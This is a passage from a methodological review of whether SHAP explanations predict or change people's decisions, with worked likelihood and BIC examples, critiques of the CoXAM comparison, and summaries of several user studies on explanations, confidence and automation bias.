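*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) counted the features people mentioned with and without AI support. In the experiment, 375 participants in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 features such as age and education. One group worked alone. The others saw an AI's estimate, SHAP values presented as evidence for and against a high income, or both. One of these groups had to click a button to see the evidence. Afterward, all participants described in their own words how they had decided.

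Among participants who worked alone, 92% mentioned at least one feature, compared with 51% to 66% in the AI groups. Participants who worked alone mentioned 3.08 features on average, compared with 1.59 to 2.01 in the AI groups. Most of this difference arose because more people in the AI groups mentioned no features. Dividing each average by the share of participants who mentioned any feature gives the average among those participants, which is 3.4 for those working alone and between 2.8 and 3.7 for the AI groups.

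Kornowicz suggests that people with AI support may have left some of the thinking to the AI. This is plausible, but their descriptions could also have changed without their thinking changing. Between 38% and 53% of the people in the AI groups mentioned the AI. Someone who writes that they compared its estimate with their own impression has not said which features that impression came from. Someone who copied the AI's estimate would have used its features indirectly, without being able to name them.

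In the group with buttons, 63% of participants opened the evidence for all four people, and 55% mentioned at least one feature afterward. Participants could have opened the evidence without reading it or changing their estimate because of it.

### Intuition about the answer, the features and the AI

A list of features may leave out some of what people use. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help, then interviewed them. The participants saw either scores for each feature or similar examples from the AI's training data.

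The study found three ways people used their own intuition to overrule the AI. Some had a strong sense of the right answer before they considered the AI's. Others had views about which features should matter and rejected the AI's answer when the explanation conflicted with them. People also judged that the AI was probably unreliable in a particular case because of its general limitations.

These routes are hard to capture as feature weights. Suppose an explanation gives marital status a high score, and someone rejects the AI's answer because they consider marital status irrelevant to income. The feature affected their decision about the AI but not their own estimate of the income. A model of their estimates might give it no weight, although they would rightly say it mattered. Someone who distrusts the AI in general may have no specific feature to name.

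Most participants had experience with machine learning, 73% had graduate degrees, and thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more carefully than usual. The study is therefore better evidence that these routes exist than of how common they are. It also shows why researchers need to specify what they mean by "Which features mattered?", which could refer to the person's view of the case, the AI's calculation, or the reason for trusting one over the other.

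### Which measure suits which claim

Researchers need only record what people change to test whether global SHAP importance predicts those changes. The direct test did this, and participants' explanations of their choices would not have altered the result.

To show that people rely on the same features as an AI, researchers need to train a model of each person's decisions on cases in which the features vary independently. They can then compare that model's SHAP ranking with the AI's, computing both on the same cases so that a different mix of cases doesn't create a difference in the rankings. To show that people understand the AI, researchers need to ask them what it would do, especially in cases such as the applicant with sufficient income and a default. Asking for importance scores instead would penalize the expert who correctly says that both conditions count.

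Clicks and eye movements are good evidence of whether people consulted an explanation. Self-reports are most useful for identifying reasons that have little visible effect on decisions, such as a belief that the AI should not use a feature.

Self-reports may also help researchers choose between two reasoning strategies that fit a group's answers equally well. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, between 35% and 47% of participants named the full combination of shortcuts that best fitted their choices, compared with 17% expected by chance. That is too inaccurate to settle how any one person decided.

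## Whether beating chance is a strong enough test

Researchers can test forecasts against records of which feature people change, but a forecast's score means little until it is compared with the scores of other forecasts. The direct test compared global SHAP importance with random choice and with CoXAM, the cognitive model. Random choice is a weak baseline because a forecast can beat it while getting most of the ranking wrong.

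### Forty choices by one person

Suppose a network uses six features, A to F, and one person makes 40 counterfactual choices.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of global SHAP importance | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Times the person chose the feature | 20 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The NLL of the SHAP forecast is

−(20 ln 0.40 + 4 ln 0.20 + 10 ln 0.16 + 2 ln 0.12 + 4 ln 0.08) = 57.4

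Random guessing scores 40 ln 6 = 71.7. The SHAP forecast scores 14.2 lower, so it gives this person's choices about 1.5 million times the probability that guessing does. The next table shows how other forecasts do on the same choices.

| Forecast | NLL |
|---|---|
| SHAP shares assigned to the features at random (average) | 81.5 |
| Random choice | 71.7 |
| A keeps its share of 0.40, the other five shares assigned at random (average) | 63.6 |
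| A gets 0.40, the other five get 0.12 each | 60.7 |
| SHAP shares | 57.4 |
| SHAP shares with B and C swapped | 56.1 |
| The person's own frequencies | 52.1 |

Shuffled shares do worse than random choice, as any uneven forecast does on average if unrelated to what people pick. SHAP beats the shuffled shares, so it matters which feature gets which share. But most of SHAP's lead over them comes from one feature, A. If A keeps its own share, 114 of the 120 ways to arrange the other five shares still beat random choice. A forecast that picks out A and treats the rest as equal gets 77% of SHAP's improvement over chance.

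Beating chance therefore does not confirm the ranking. In this example, the person picked C more often than B, and swapping the shares of B and C improves the score, so the choices favor a different ranking. A researcher who reported only 57.4 against 71.7 would miss this.

The person's own frequencies score as well on these choices as any fixed set of six probabilities can. Nobody could have used them as a forecast, because they come from the choices being forecast.

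*Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) contains a similar case with real data. A participant made 64 choices between two options, so random choice has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 44.36. A model based on memories of past outcomes has an NLL of 35.65, meaning the participant's choices are about 6,000 times more likely under that model than under chance. A rival model that learns the value of each option from rewards has an NLL of 30.11, meaning the choices are about 250 times more likely under it than under the memory model. The memory model was therefore probably the wrong one for that person, even though it beat chance decisively.

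### CoXAM's lead after a penalty for its parameters

CoXAM is harder to beat than chance, but its comparison with global SHAP importance was uneven because Rawshan and colleagues fitted only CoXAM to each participant.

BIC is meant to correct for this, and it does in the table for the forward task. For rules on wine, twice CoXAM's NLL of 18.9 is 37.8, and the published BIC is 48.8. The difference of 11.0 matches the penalty for three parameters, 3 ln 40 = 11.1, apart from rounding. In the table for the counterfactual task, however, every BIC for CoXAM is exactly twice its NLL, as it would be if no parameters had been fitted.

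The last two columns below add a penalty for two or three parameters. They were recalculated from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Data | Explanation | Global SHAP | CoXAM as published | CoXAM, two parameters | CoXAM, three parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Rules | 84.2 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| Wine | Weights | 112.6 | 103.6 | 111.0 | 114.7 |
| Wine | Mix | 109.4 | 90.0 | 97.4 | 101.1 |
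| Mushrooms | Rules | 100.4 | 91.6 | 99.0 | 102.7 |
| Mushrooms | Weights | 110.2 | 101.2 | 108.6 | 112.3 |
| Mushrooms | Mix | 102.0 | 93.2 | 100.6 | 104.3 |

(For the mix on wine, the published 106.4 for global SHAP is probably a misprint for 109.4, which is twice the NLL. CoXAM has the better score there with either number.)

Global SHAP importance has the lower BIC in four of the six groups when the penalty is for three parameters. If the penalty is for two parameters (7.4 points), CoXAM has the lower BIC in all six groups, but by less than 2 points in four of them.

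CoXAM's three parameters on this task are the memory threshold, the cost of time and the margin by which a change overshoots its target. Arguably only the first two should count, because the margin determines how far the slider moves and can affect the choice of feature only indirectly.

Even the penalty for two parameters may be too harsh. BIC assumes that the parameters were fitted to minimize NLL alone, but CoXAM's were fitted to minimize the sum of the NLL and the average error in predicting the sizes of people's changes, so its NLL could probably have been somewhat lower.

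For an average participant, a BIC difference of 2 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, which are far too low to say which forecast describes one person better. CoXAM's advantage is convincing only for the mix on wine, where it leads by 8 points even after the full penalty.

Counting parameters is also a crude measure of flexibility, since one parameter can change a model's predictions a lot and another hardly at all. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), a study of how people compare options, measures flexibility directly by fitting each model to synthetic data. A model gets a restrictiveness score of 1 if it fits these data no better than a simple baseline, and 0 if it fits them perfectly.

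Researchers could test CoXAM the same way by simulating people who choose at random, fitting the three parameters to each one, and measuring how far the average NLL falls below 71.7. If it fell by 4 or 5 points, CoXAM's lead over SHAP in most groups could come from its flexibility alone.

### Simpler forecasts that might do as well

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists, says that competing models "should not be strawmen" and that researchers should put equal effort into fitting them. Several simple forecasts could plausibly have done well in the counterfactual task, but Rawshan and colleagues did not report them.

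| Baseline | Probability of choosing a feature | Parameters fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed features | Equal for every feature in the table or tree, close to zero for the rest | None |
| Displayed weights | Proportional to the size of the factor on the screen | None |
| Repetition | Highest for features the person changed recently | One or two |
| Correlation | Proportional to the strength of the feature's correlation with the network's output | None |
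| Permutation importance | Proportional to how much the network's error rises after someone shuffles the feature's values | None |
| Local SHAP | Proportional to the size of the feature's SHAP value for the case | None |
| Fitted power | Proportional to global SHAP importance raised to a power | One |

Some participants saw a tree two levels deep, which can test at most three features, or a table in which only three features had factors. If a participant chose equally often among three displayed features, the first baseline would score 40 ln 3 = 43.9. That is better than SHAP's score in five of the six groups, although SHAP's scores also include people who saw larger trees and full tables.

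The baseline can be roughly adjusted for the groups with weights. If half the participants saw three factors and chose only from those, and the other half saw all six, the baseline would average (43.9 + 71.7)/2 = 57.8. Global SHAP importance scored 56.3 on wine and 55.1 on mushrooms. People choosing among the features they were shown could then account for about 90% of its improvement over chance on wine and 84% on mushrooms.

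People may have sometimes chosen features that weren't displayed. A strict version of the baseline would give a hidden feature a probability of zero, and a single choice of that feature would make the NLL infinite. Spreading 5% of the probability over all six features avoids this. Over 40 choices, the NLL is then 45.0 for someone who always chooses one of the three displayed features and 59.6 for someone who chooses a hidden feature four times.

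The displayed-weights baseline uses CoXAM's strategy of choosing features in proportion to their factors. If it matched CoXAM's score for people shown weights, the rest of the program, including its memory and time penalty, would add nothing to predicting which feature they choose.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general method. It trains a machine-learning model on exactly the information a participant would see, such as a case and its explanation, and tests how well that model answers the study's questions. In one task, it must predict whether the output of the model being explained would rise if a particular feature increased. The method measures how much useful information a display contains. To serve as a baseline here, the trained model would have to learn to predict people's choices instead of the right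 answers.

Rawshan and colleagues considered this method for the forward task but found it hard to give an ordinary machine-learning model an explanation that is the same for every case. They used predictions from the displayed tree or weights instead. They could have done something similar for the counterfactual choices.

**What the person did last time.** People tend to repeat themselves, and adding this tendency usually improves models of choice, as *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* notes. The guide for psychologists includes a standard version called a choice kernel. It keeps a running score Kⱼ for each option and updates it after every choice:

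Kⱼ′ = Kⱼ + α(cⱼ − Kⱼ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the person just chose option j and 0 otherwise, and α controls how quickly the influence of old choices fades. Options with higher scores get higher probabilities, and a second parameter sets how strongly the scores affect these probabilities.

A simpler version with one parameter is enough to show the effect. If the person with the 40 choices changed the same feature as on the previous trial 26 times out of 39, a model could give the previous trial's feature a probability of 2/3 and split the rest equally among the other five. Its NLL would be ln 6 + 26 ln 1.5 + 13 ln 15 = 47.5. This beats SHAP, and it also beats the person's own frequencies because those ignore the order of the choices.

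Comparison with a choice kernel matters most for CoXAM, which explains many of the trials with rules as people repeating an earlier change. If a choice kernel predicted these people's choices equally well, CoXAM's lead over SHAP would be evidence that people repeat earlier changes, but not that they use its other strategies.

In other tasks, repetition does not fully explain people's choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained language models to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. When the researchers hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. But a model trained only on choice history might have done better than one trained on everything and then tested without most of it. Participants in the counterfactual task also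 received no feedback, so they had less reason to stop repeating their choices.

A model can also score well on individual choices and still miss how often people repeat them. Simulated people who draw features from the example's SHAP shares would repeat their last choice about 25% of the time, whereas the real person does so 67% of the time. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found a more serious mismatch in Centaur, a large language model trained on people's choices. Centaur predicted people's next choices better than the model it was built from, but when it made the choices itself in a task where the better option changed partway through, it sometimes failed to adapt at all.

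People could learn which features matter without learning their SHAP values. In a linear model with independent features, the size of a feature's correlation with the output is proportional to |w| times the feature's standard deviation, where w is the feature's weight. Its global SHAP importance is |w| times its average distance from its mean. If all the features have distributions of the same shape, the two measures give each feature the same share of the total importance, so no number of choices could show which one people had learned.

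Permutation importance would rank the features in such a model the same way but give them different shares. With squared error, the rise in error from permuting a feature is proportional to the square of its global SHAP importance. In the example, A's share would rise from 0.40 to 0.65, and the NLL would be 59.1 instead of 57.4. Since both methods rank the features in the same order, a difference that small would reflect the sizes of the shares.

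**Fitting SHAP to the person.** The published comparison allowed CoXAM to adjust to each participant but held SHAP fixed. A fairer version would raise global SHAP importance to a power β chosen for each person:

P(j) = Iⱼ^β / Σ Iᵣ^β

With β = 0 this is random choice, with β = 1 it is the usual forecast, and with a large β it nearly always predicts the top feature. The best β for the person in the example is about 1.35, but it lowers the NLL only from 57.4 to 56.5, which is too little to offset the 3.7-point BIC penalty for adding β.

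The extra parameter greatly improves the forecast for a person with a strong habit. Suppose someone chooses A 36 times and B four times. The usual forecast never gives A a probability above 0.40, so it scores 39.4. Setting β = 4 raises the probability of A to 0.91 and improves the score to 14.8. This gain is not evidence about reasoning strategies, because the ranking is unchanged.

Researchers could use local SHAP values to test whether people adapt their choices to each wine. People would seem to be doing so if local values predicted their choices better than global importance did, and would seem to have a favorite feature if global importance predicted them better. Both forecasts should have a fitted power, or the result might depend on which one spreads its probabilities more evenly. Researchers could also restrict the local forecast to features that support the network's current answer,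 since those are the natural candidates for someone who wants to reverse it.

### Predicting new choices

A more direct check than BIC is to fit the parameters on some choices and test the forecast on others.

Suppose that the 40 choices in the example divide as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 choices | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Last 20 choices | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

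Over all 40 choices, the person's own frequencies beat SHAP by 5.3 points. But frequencies from the first half give D a probability of zero, and the person chooses D twice in the second half, so these frequencies fail completely. Adding one to every count avoids the zeros, and the frequencies then score 31.4 on the second half. The SHAP shares predict these new choices slightly better, with a score of 30.6, while random choice scores 35.8.

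Researchers can use cross-validation to avoid relying on a single split of the data. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. When people repeat their choices, the parts should be blocks of consecutive trials, because otherwise a test choice may fall between two nearly identical choices used to fit the model.

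The direct test already offers a good opportunity for this. Two of CoXAM's parameters, the memory threshold and the cost of time, are also in the version that Rawshan and colleagues fitted to each participant's forward predictions. The researchers could use those fitted values, set the margin to a typical value, and predict which features the same person changes later. Neither CoXAM nor SHAP would then have parameters fitted to the choices, so the penalty would no longer matter.

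The data researchers hold out should match the claim they want to make. Testing on a participant's later choices shows whether a forecast works for someone whose earlier behavior is on record. A company that wants to predict what new customers will do needs a test on new people. For that test, CoXAM would have to use typical parameter values from earlier participants. Anyone who plans to use a forecast for other models should fit it on the wine data and test it on the mushroom data.

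Testing models on new experiments can give a very different answer from testing them on new participants in familiar ones. Eight of Oh and Gobet's models had almost the same negative log-likelihood (NLL) on new participants, between 0.509 and 0.537 per choice, but ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on new experiments. Global SHAP importance has an advantage on new experiments because it needs no data about people.

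### Differences between participants

The scores in the counterfactual table are averages over participants, without any measure of how much people differed. An average lead of 4 or 5 points could mean that CoXAM predicts nearly everyone slightly better, or that it predicts a few people much better.

The habitual chooser shows how easily the second could happen. Fitting a power improved the forecast for that person by 24.6 points. Each group had about 57 people, so ten habitual choosers in a group would give the fitted forecast an average lead of 4.3 points even if fitting gained nothing for the other 47. CoXAM's average lead over global SHAP was between 4.4 and 4.5 points in four of the six groups.

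CoAX, the companion study on forward predictions, shows how much participants can vary. For people who saw no explanation, the CoAX model's average BIC was only 0.7 points better than the nearest-neighbor method's, with standard deviations of 7.9 and 5.0. If assignment followed the planned proportions, about 48 people were in this group. The uncertainty of the 0.7-point difference depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated across people. Even with a perfect correlation, the standard error would be (7.9 − 5.0)/√48 = 0.42, so the difference would be less than two standard errors from zero. With no correlation, the standard error would be 1.35.

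For the direct test, researchers could calculate the gap between SHAP and CoXAM for each participant and resample the participants many times to see how much the average gap varies. They should resample whole participants because one person's 40 choices are not independent. A plot of the individual gaps would also show whether a few people account for the lead.

Adding up evidence across people can hide such differences. A common method multiplies the likelihoods of all participants, so an average lead of 1 point in NLL becomes odds of e⁵⁷ to 1 in a group of 57. This method assumes that the same model applies to everyone, and according to *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection*, Piray has argued that it can cause extremely high rates of false positives. The alternative is to let the best model differ between people and estimate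 how many people each model describes.

Combining people's data before fitting a model is even riskier. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* cites a comparison of three models of how people parse sentences, in which one model fitted the averaged data best but another consistently fitted the individuals better. Similarly, if 40% of people always change alcohol and 20% always change sulphates, the group's choices of wine features could match the SHAP shares even though nobody chooses features in proportion to their importance.

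### How predictable the choices are

A comparison with chance also needs an estimate of the highest accuracy possible, because people do not always choose the same way in the same situation. Fudenberg and colleagues note that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting the direction of stock prices but a failure in predicting the movement of the Earth.

Their measure, completeness, is the share of the possible improvement over a naive rule that a model achieves:

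completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

A leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete even though its errors looked large, while the best model tested of how people try to produce random sequences was only 24% complete. Global SHAP importance achieved 64% to 83% of CoXAM's improvement over chance. This ratio has the same form as completeness, but it uses CoXAM's score in place of the lowest achievable error. If a model can predict these choices better than CoXAM does, the true percentages are lower.

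Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error by looking up in other data how people responded to each exact case. This requires many responses to the same cases, so for wines described by six continuous measurements, researchers would have to give the same wines to many participants.

They could also show each participant some of the wines twice. Let *a* be the proportion of repeated wines for which the person picks the same feature both times. If the two choices are independent, no forecast based on the person and the wine can have an expected NLL over 40 choices below

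−40 ln a

Someone who picks feature j with probability pⱼ repeats the choice with probability Σ pⱼ². The average logarithm of the pⱼ cannot exceed the logarithm of that sum.

The table applies this to the group with rules on wine, where global SHAP importance scored 42.1 and CoXAM 35.6. The consistency rates are invented because the study did not report any.

| Same choice on repeated wines | Lowest possible NLL | Completeness of global SHAP | Completeness of CoXAM |
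|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20.4 | At least 58% | At least 70% |
| 45% | 31.9 | At least 74% | At least 91% |

If people give the same answer to a repeated question only 45% of the time, a better theory of reasoning could hardly improve on CoXAM. If they do so 60% of the time, a better theory may improve on it considerably. The repeats would have to be far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer. A tendency to keep changing the same feature would also make people look more consistent about each wine than they are.

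Global SHAP importance makes the same forecast for everyone, so it faces a stricter limit, which depends on how often different people choose the same feature. Its NLL of 42.1 is possible only if two choices drawn at random from the group match at least e^(−42.1/40) = 35% of the time, about twice the rate for random choice. If different people shown the same wine agreed 40% of the time, no forecast that ignored who was choosing could score below 36.7, and SHAP would already have achieved at least 84% of the possible improvement.

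## Whether people who are shown SHAP values act on them

The participants in the direct test never saw SHAP values, so even perfect predictions of their choices would not show how people respond to SHAP explanations. People who use SHAP at work usually see the values, often as a bar chart beside the model's prediction. If they act on the values, the values should predict their decisions better when shown than when hidden. If the values are also informative, people should make better decisions with real values than with random ones.

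### Hidden, real and random values

Suppose ten people try to get a loan for the applicant with sufficient income and a past default. They see local SHAP values of +0.225 for income and −0.675 for the credit record, and eight of them remove the default. Eight in ten might have done so without seeing the SHAP values, because they knew the lender's rule or because a default is an obvious reason to refuse a loan. Giving a second group the same choice without SHAP values would show whether the values made a difference.

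A third group could see random values, which researchers call a placebo explanation because they look real but contain nothing that could help. Some people in this group would happen to see the long negative bar on income. If eight in ten of them still remove the default, they are ignoring the bars. If only three in ten do and the rest raise the income, the bars have changed about half of the choices. Random values have no connection to the case, so any link between the bars and people's choices must come from people reading the bars.

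Experiments also have to separate the effect of SHAP from the effect of the prediction that usually comes with it.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Prediction only, against no AI | The effect of the prediction |
| Prediction with SHAP, against prediction only | The effect of adding an explanation, whatever it contains |
| Real SHAP values, against random values | The effect of the information in the values |

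The answer may also depend on what the researchers measure. Someone may notice the credit record because of its long bar and still decide as they would have done anyway. An explanation can also persuade people to change decisions that were right. For yes-or-no decisions, the accuracy that people gain by switching to the AI's answer is

gain = R × s_R − W × s_W

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether people act on an explanation, and studies that report only accuracy can miss a large influence. Suppose that out of 100 cases, there are 20 in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and 15 in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. If people switch to the AI's answer 40% of the time in both situations, they gain 8 correct answers and lose 6. If an explanation raises both rates to 60%, they gain 12 and lose 9. People then switch in seven more cases but get only one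 more answer right.

### Accuracy and confidence

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in absent features. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, decided whether each case was a risk. The cases came from five datasets, one of which consisted of real financial transactions. Participants reviewed some cases without an explanation and others with a bar chart of SHAP values and short written reasons derived from them.

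No version of the explanation reliably changed accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times those in reviews without an explanation, and chance could explain all of these differences. Confidence rose more clearly with three of the versions, where the odds of reporting a higher level were about 1.5 to 1.6 times as high as without an explanation. The conditional version, which can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, raised confidence the most. Another version left confidence almost unchanged, with an odds ratio of 1.02.

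Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Their results make this plausible, but higher confidence does not establish that anyone followed the model more often, because people can feel surer of a decision they would have made anyway.

The audit also examined whether standard measures of explanation quality predict how people will respond. One measure restores a case's features in order of importance and records how quickly the model regains its certainty. The version of SHAP that scored best on it (0.95, where higher is better) replaces absent features only with values from cases with particular model outputs, and participants found this version less clear than average. The version they found clearest scored only 0.75 and draws each absent feature's value separately from the whole dataset. None of the standard measures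 was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and participants were less confident when explanations concentrated the credit on a few features. Since no version clearly changed participants' accuracy, the audit could not identify a measure that predicts better decisions.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared SHAP with other kinds of explanation by asking 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. One group had no AI, and a second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. The other four groups saw all this plus one kind of explanation: SHAP values, similar applications, an if-then rule, or examples of changes that would reverse the prediction.

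SHAP was estimated to raise the odds of a correct decision by about 40% (p = 0.035). Cau and Spano had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, so they did not count this as an improvement. The examples of changes were estimated to raise the odds by about 48% and also missed the threshold (p = 0.015). These results are weak evidence that the explanations helped, and the estimates are too uncertain to show that the explanations had no effect.

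The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer influence. The odds that participants agreed with the AI were 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low. Agreeing with the AI could not raise accuracy much, because it was right about only five of the eight applications in the main session. Someone who always followed it would have scored 62.5%.

### Changes of mind

Researchers can detect a changed decision more directly by asking people to decide both before and after they see the AI's advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues did this with 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Some saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw the importance of each feature as colored highlights, a bar chart or a written description.

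When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with the bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with the text. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of roughly 1.2 to 21 and 2 to 22. The estimate for text applies only to people without experience of AI; for people with experience, the same statistical model implies odds only about 1.8 times as high.

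These figures cannot be credited to SHAP alone. Only the bar charts and texts contained SHAP values. The groups with highlights or no explanation came from an earlier round, in which the researchers scripted the AI's answers and then created explanations to fit them. The second round used a real model, weakened so that it matched the scripted AI in getting 11 of the 15 students right. The two AIs could still have made different mistakes, some more convincing than others.

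More switching did not mean better judgment. Across all groups, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. People without experience of AI who saw the text switched far more often, but at nearly the same rate whether the AI was right (76.7%) or wrong (73.3%).

Many participants may not have read the explanations closely. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who should have seen it did not comply. In all of these cases the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Participants generally spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them.

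*How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis by Yao (2026), made a cleaner comparison because every group of trials used the same AI. In it, 70 people judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, before and after they saw the AI's advice. On some trials they saw only the prediction and its score, and on others they also saw the item's words highlighted according to their SHAP values. Yao deliberately included ten items that the AI got wrong.

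On those items, participants' final answers matched the AI's wrong answer about 61% of the time, both with the prediction alone and with the SHAP highlights, so the highlights gave no visible protection against bad advice. Some of these participants had agreed with the AI from the start, so 61% is not the rate at which it misled them. The comparison is also imprecise. With 140 trials in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points even if we treat all the trials as independent.

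### A placebo for the text

Users often see SHAP values as prose, because a language model can turn a table of values into a readable paragraph. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such paragraphs help, but it used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human users. The results are therefore at best a hint of how people would respond.

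In the placebo experiment, the language models judged the size of the error in each of 60 forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Every prompt included the features, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's overall accuracy. One condition added nothing else, another added a paragraph about the forecast, and a third added a paragraph about a different week's forecast.

| Accompanying text | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
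|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| About this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The mismatched text did about as well as the real one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, regardless of its content. The evidence for this is suggestive, because the rise in confidence was significant with the real text (p = 0.002) but narrowly missed significance with the mismatched text (p = 0.051).

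Every condition in this experiment included the real SHAP values, so it was a placebo test of the text alone. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 35.8% with only the features and 38.3% with SHAP values added, a difference of three correct answers out of 120. Chance could easily produce that difference. Two conditions in different experiments contained the same information, and their scores differed by 3.3 points.

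The task also made it hard for SHAP to show any benefit. SHAP values divide a forecast among the model's inputs, but they do not show how far the forecast is from the truth. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had "medium" errors, so someone who always answered "medium" would have been right 48.3% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in any condition of either experiment.

In another experiment, the paragraphs did have a clear effect, which was to make the judges worse at spotting unreliable forecasts. The researchers altered the past consumption figures so that they didn't fit the season, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a paragraph and 15% with one. The paragraphs accurately described SHAP values that came from corrupted data, and so made bad forecasts seem reasonable.

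### Attention and accuracy in earlier experiments

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found that SHAP values can draw attention to a feature without improving decisions. In its first experiment, 102 students decided whether a model had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They judged ten cases with only the features and the model's confidence score, then the same ten again with SHAP values.

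Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 5 percentage points, and the data ruled out a larger difference in either direction. The published test statistics imply that the gain before rounding was about 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to +3.5.

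Participants in this experiment had already committed to an answer before they saw the SHAP values, and people may stick with a first answer out of consistency. A second experiment avoided this by showing participants each case only once, with or without SHAP values. Its 57 participants judged predictions about school students' mathematics grades and wrote down their reasons. In five of the 14 cases, the SHAP values seemed to affect which features people discussed.

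| Feature | SHAP value | Replies that discussed it without SHAP | Replies that discussed it with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of absences | 0.08 | 10% | 38% |
| Previous failure | 0.05 | 25% | 44% |
| Higher education | −0.08 | 6% | 30% |
| Number of absences (another case) | 0.04 | 10% | 36% |
| Paid math classes | −0.01 | 4% | 25% |

The researchers chose these cases because the two groups' replies differed, so the table probably exaggerates the typical effect. Still, four of the five features had fairly large SHAP values for this dataset, as we would expect if long bars attract attention. People's judgments did not become detectably more accurate.

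Experts doing their normal work did no better when shown SHAP values. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues in which professional analysts looked for fraud among online purchases. Each purchase had 112 features, and an explanation showed the six most important. Analysts who saw only the transaction and the model's score lost 9.2% of possible revenue through wrong decisions, while those who also saw SHAP values lost 9.7%. The 90% intervals, 6.8% to 11.2% and 7.8% to 11.6%, mostly overlap. Two other explanation methods didn't improve results either.

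Null results like this could mean that the analysts overlooked useful information or that the explanations contained none. Martin and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with the method of Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model stands in for the participant. They trained this simulated user to recognize fraud on 1,000 transactions and tested it on 500 others. Its decisions lost 9.7% of revenue when it had only the score from the model being explained, and 8.1% when it also had SHAP values. The intervals overlapped widely, so the SHAP values had no clear benefit even for a simulated user, which cannot get tired or bored.

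SHAP values come from the model and the case, so they add no new facts about whether a purchase is fraudulent. They can help only by making the available information easier to use, for instance by pointing a busy analyst to six of 112 features. A simulated user doesn't need that help, so testing with one may underestimate how much an explanation can help a person.

The fraud data also allow a rough test of whether displayed SHAP values predict decisions. For purchases that analysts had reviewed with SHAP values, Martin and colleagues compared how well the fraud model's score and the simulated user with SHAP values predicted the analysts' decisions. They measured the probability that each predictor gives a higher score to a purchase the analysts called fraud than to one they accepted, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probability was 0.703 for the model's score and 0.731 for the simulated user.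 This small difference provides little evidence that the SHAP values influenced the analysts beyond the score.

But the simulated user was trained to detect fraud, not to imitate analysts. A more direct test would train two models to predict the analysts' decisions, one with the displayed SHAP values among its inputs and one without, and compare how well they predict decisions on new purchases. Researchers would then have to repeat the comparison for analysts who had not seen the values, because SHAP values might predict decisions in both groups if experienced analysts already look at the features that matter.

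### Random importances and prior beliefs

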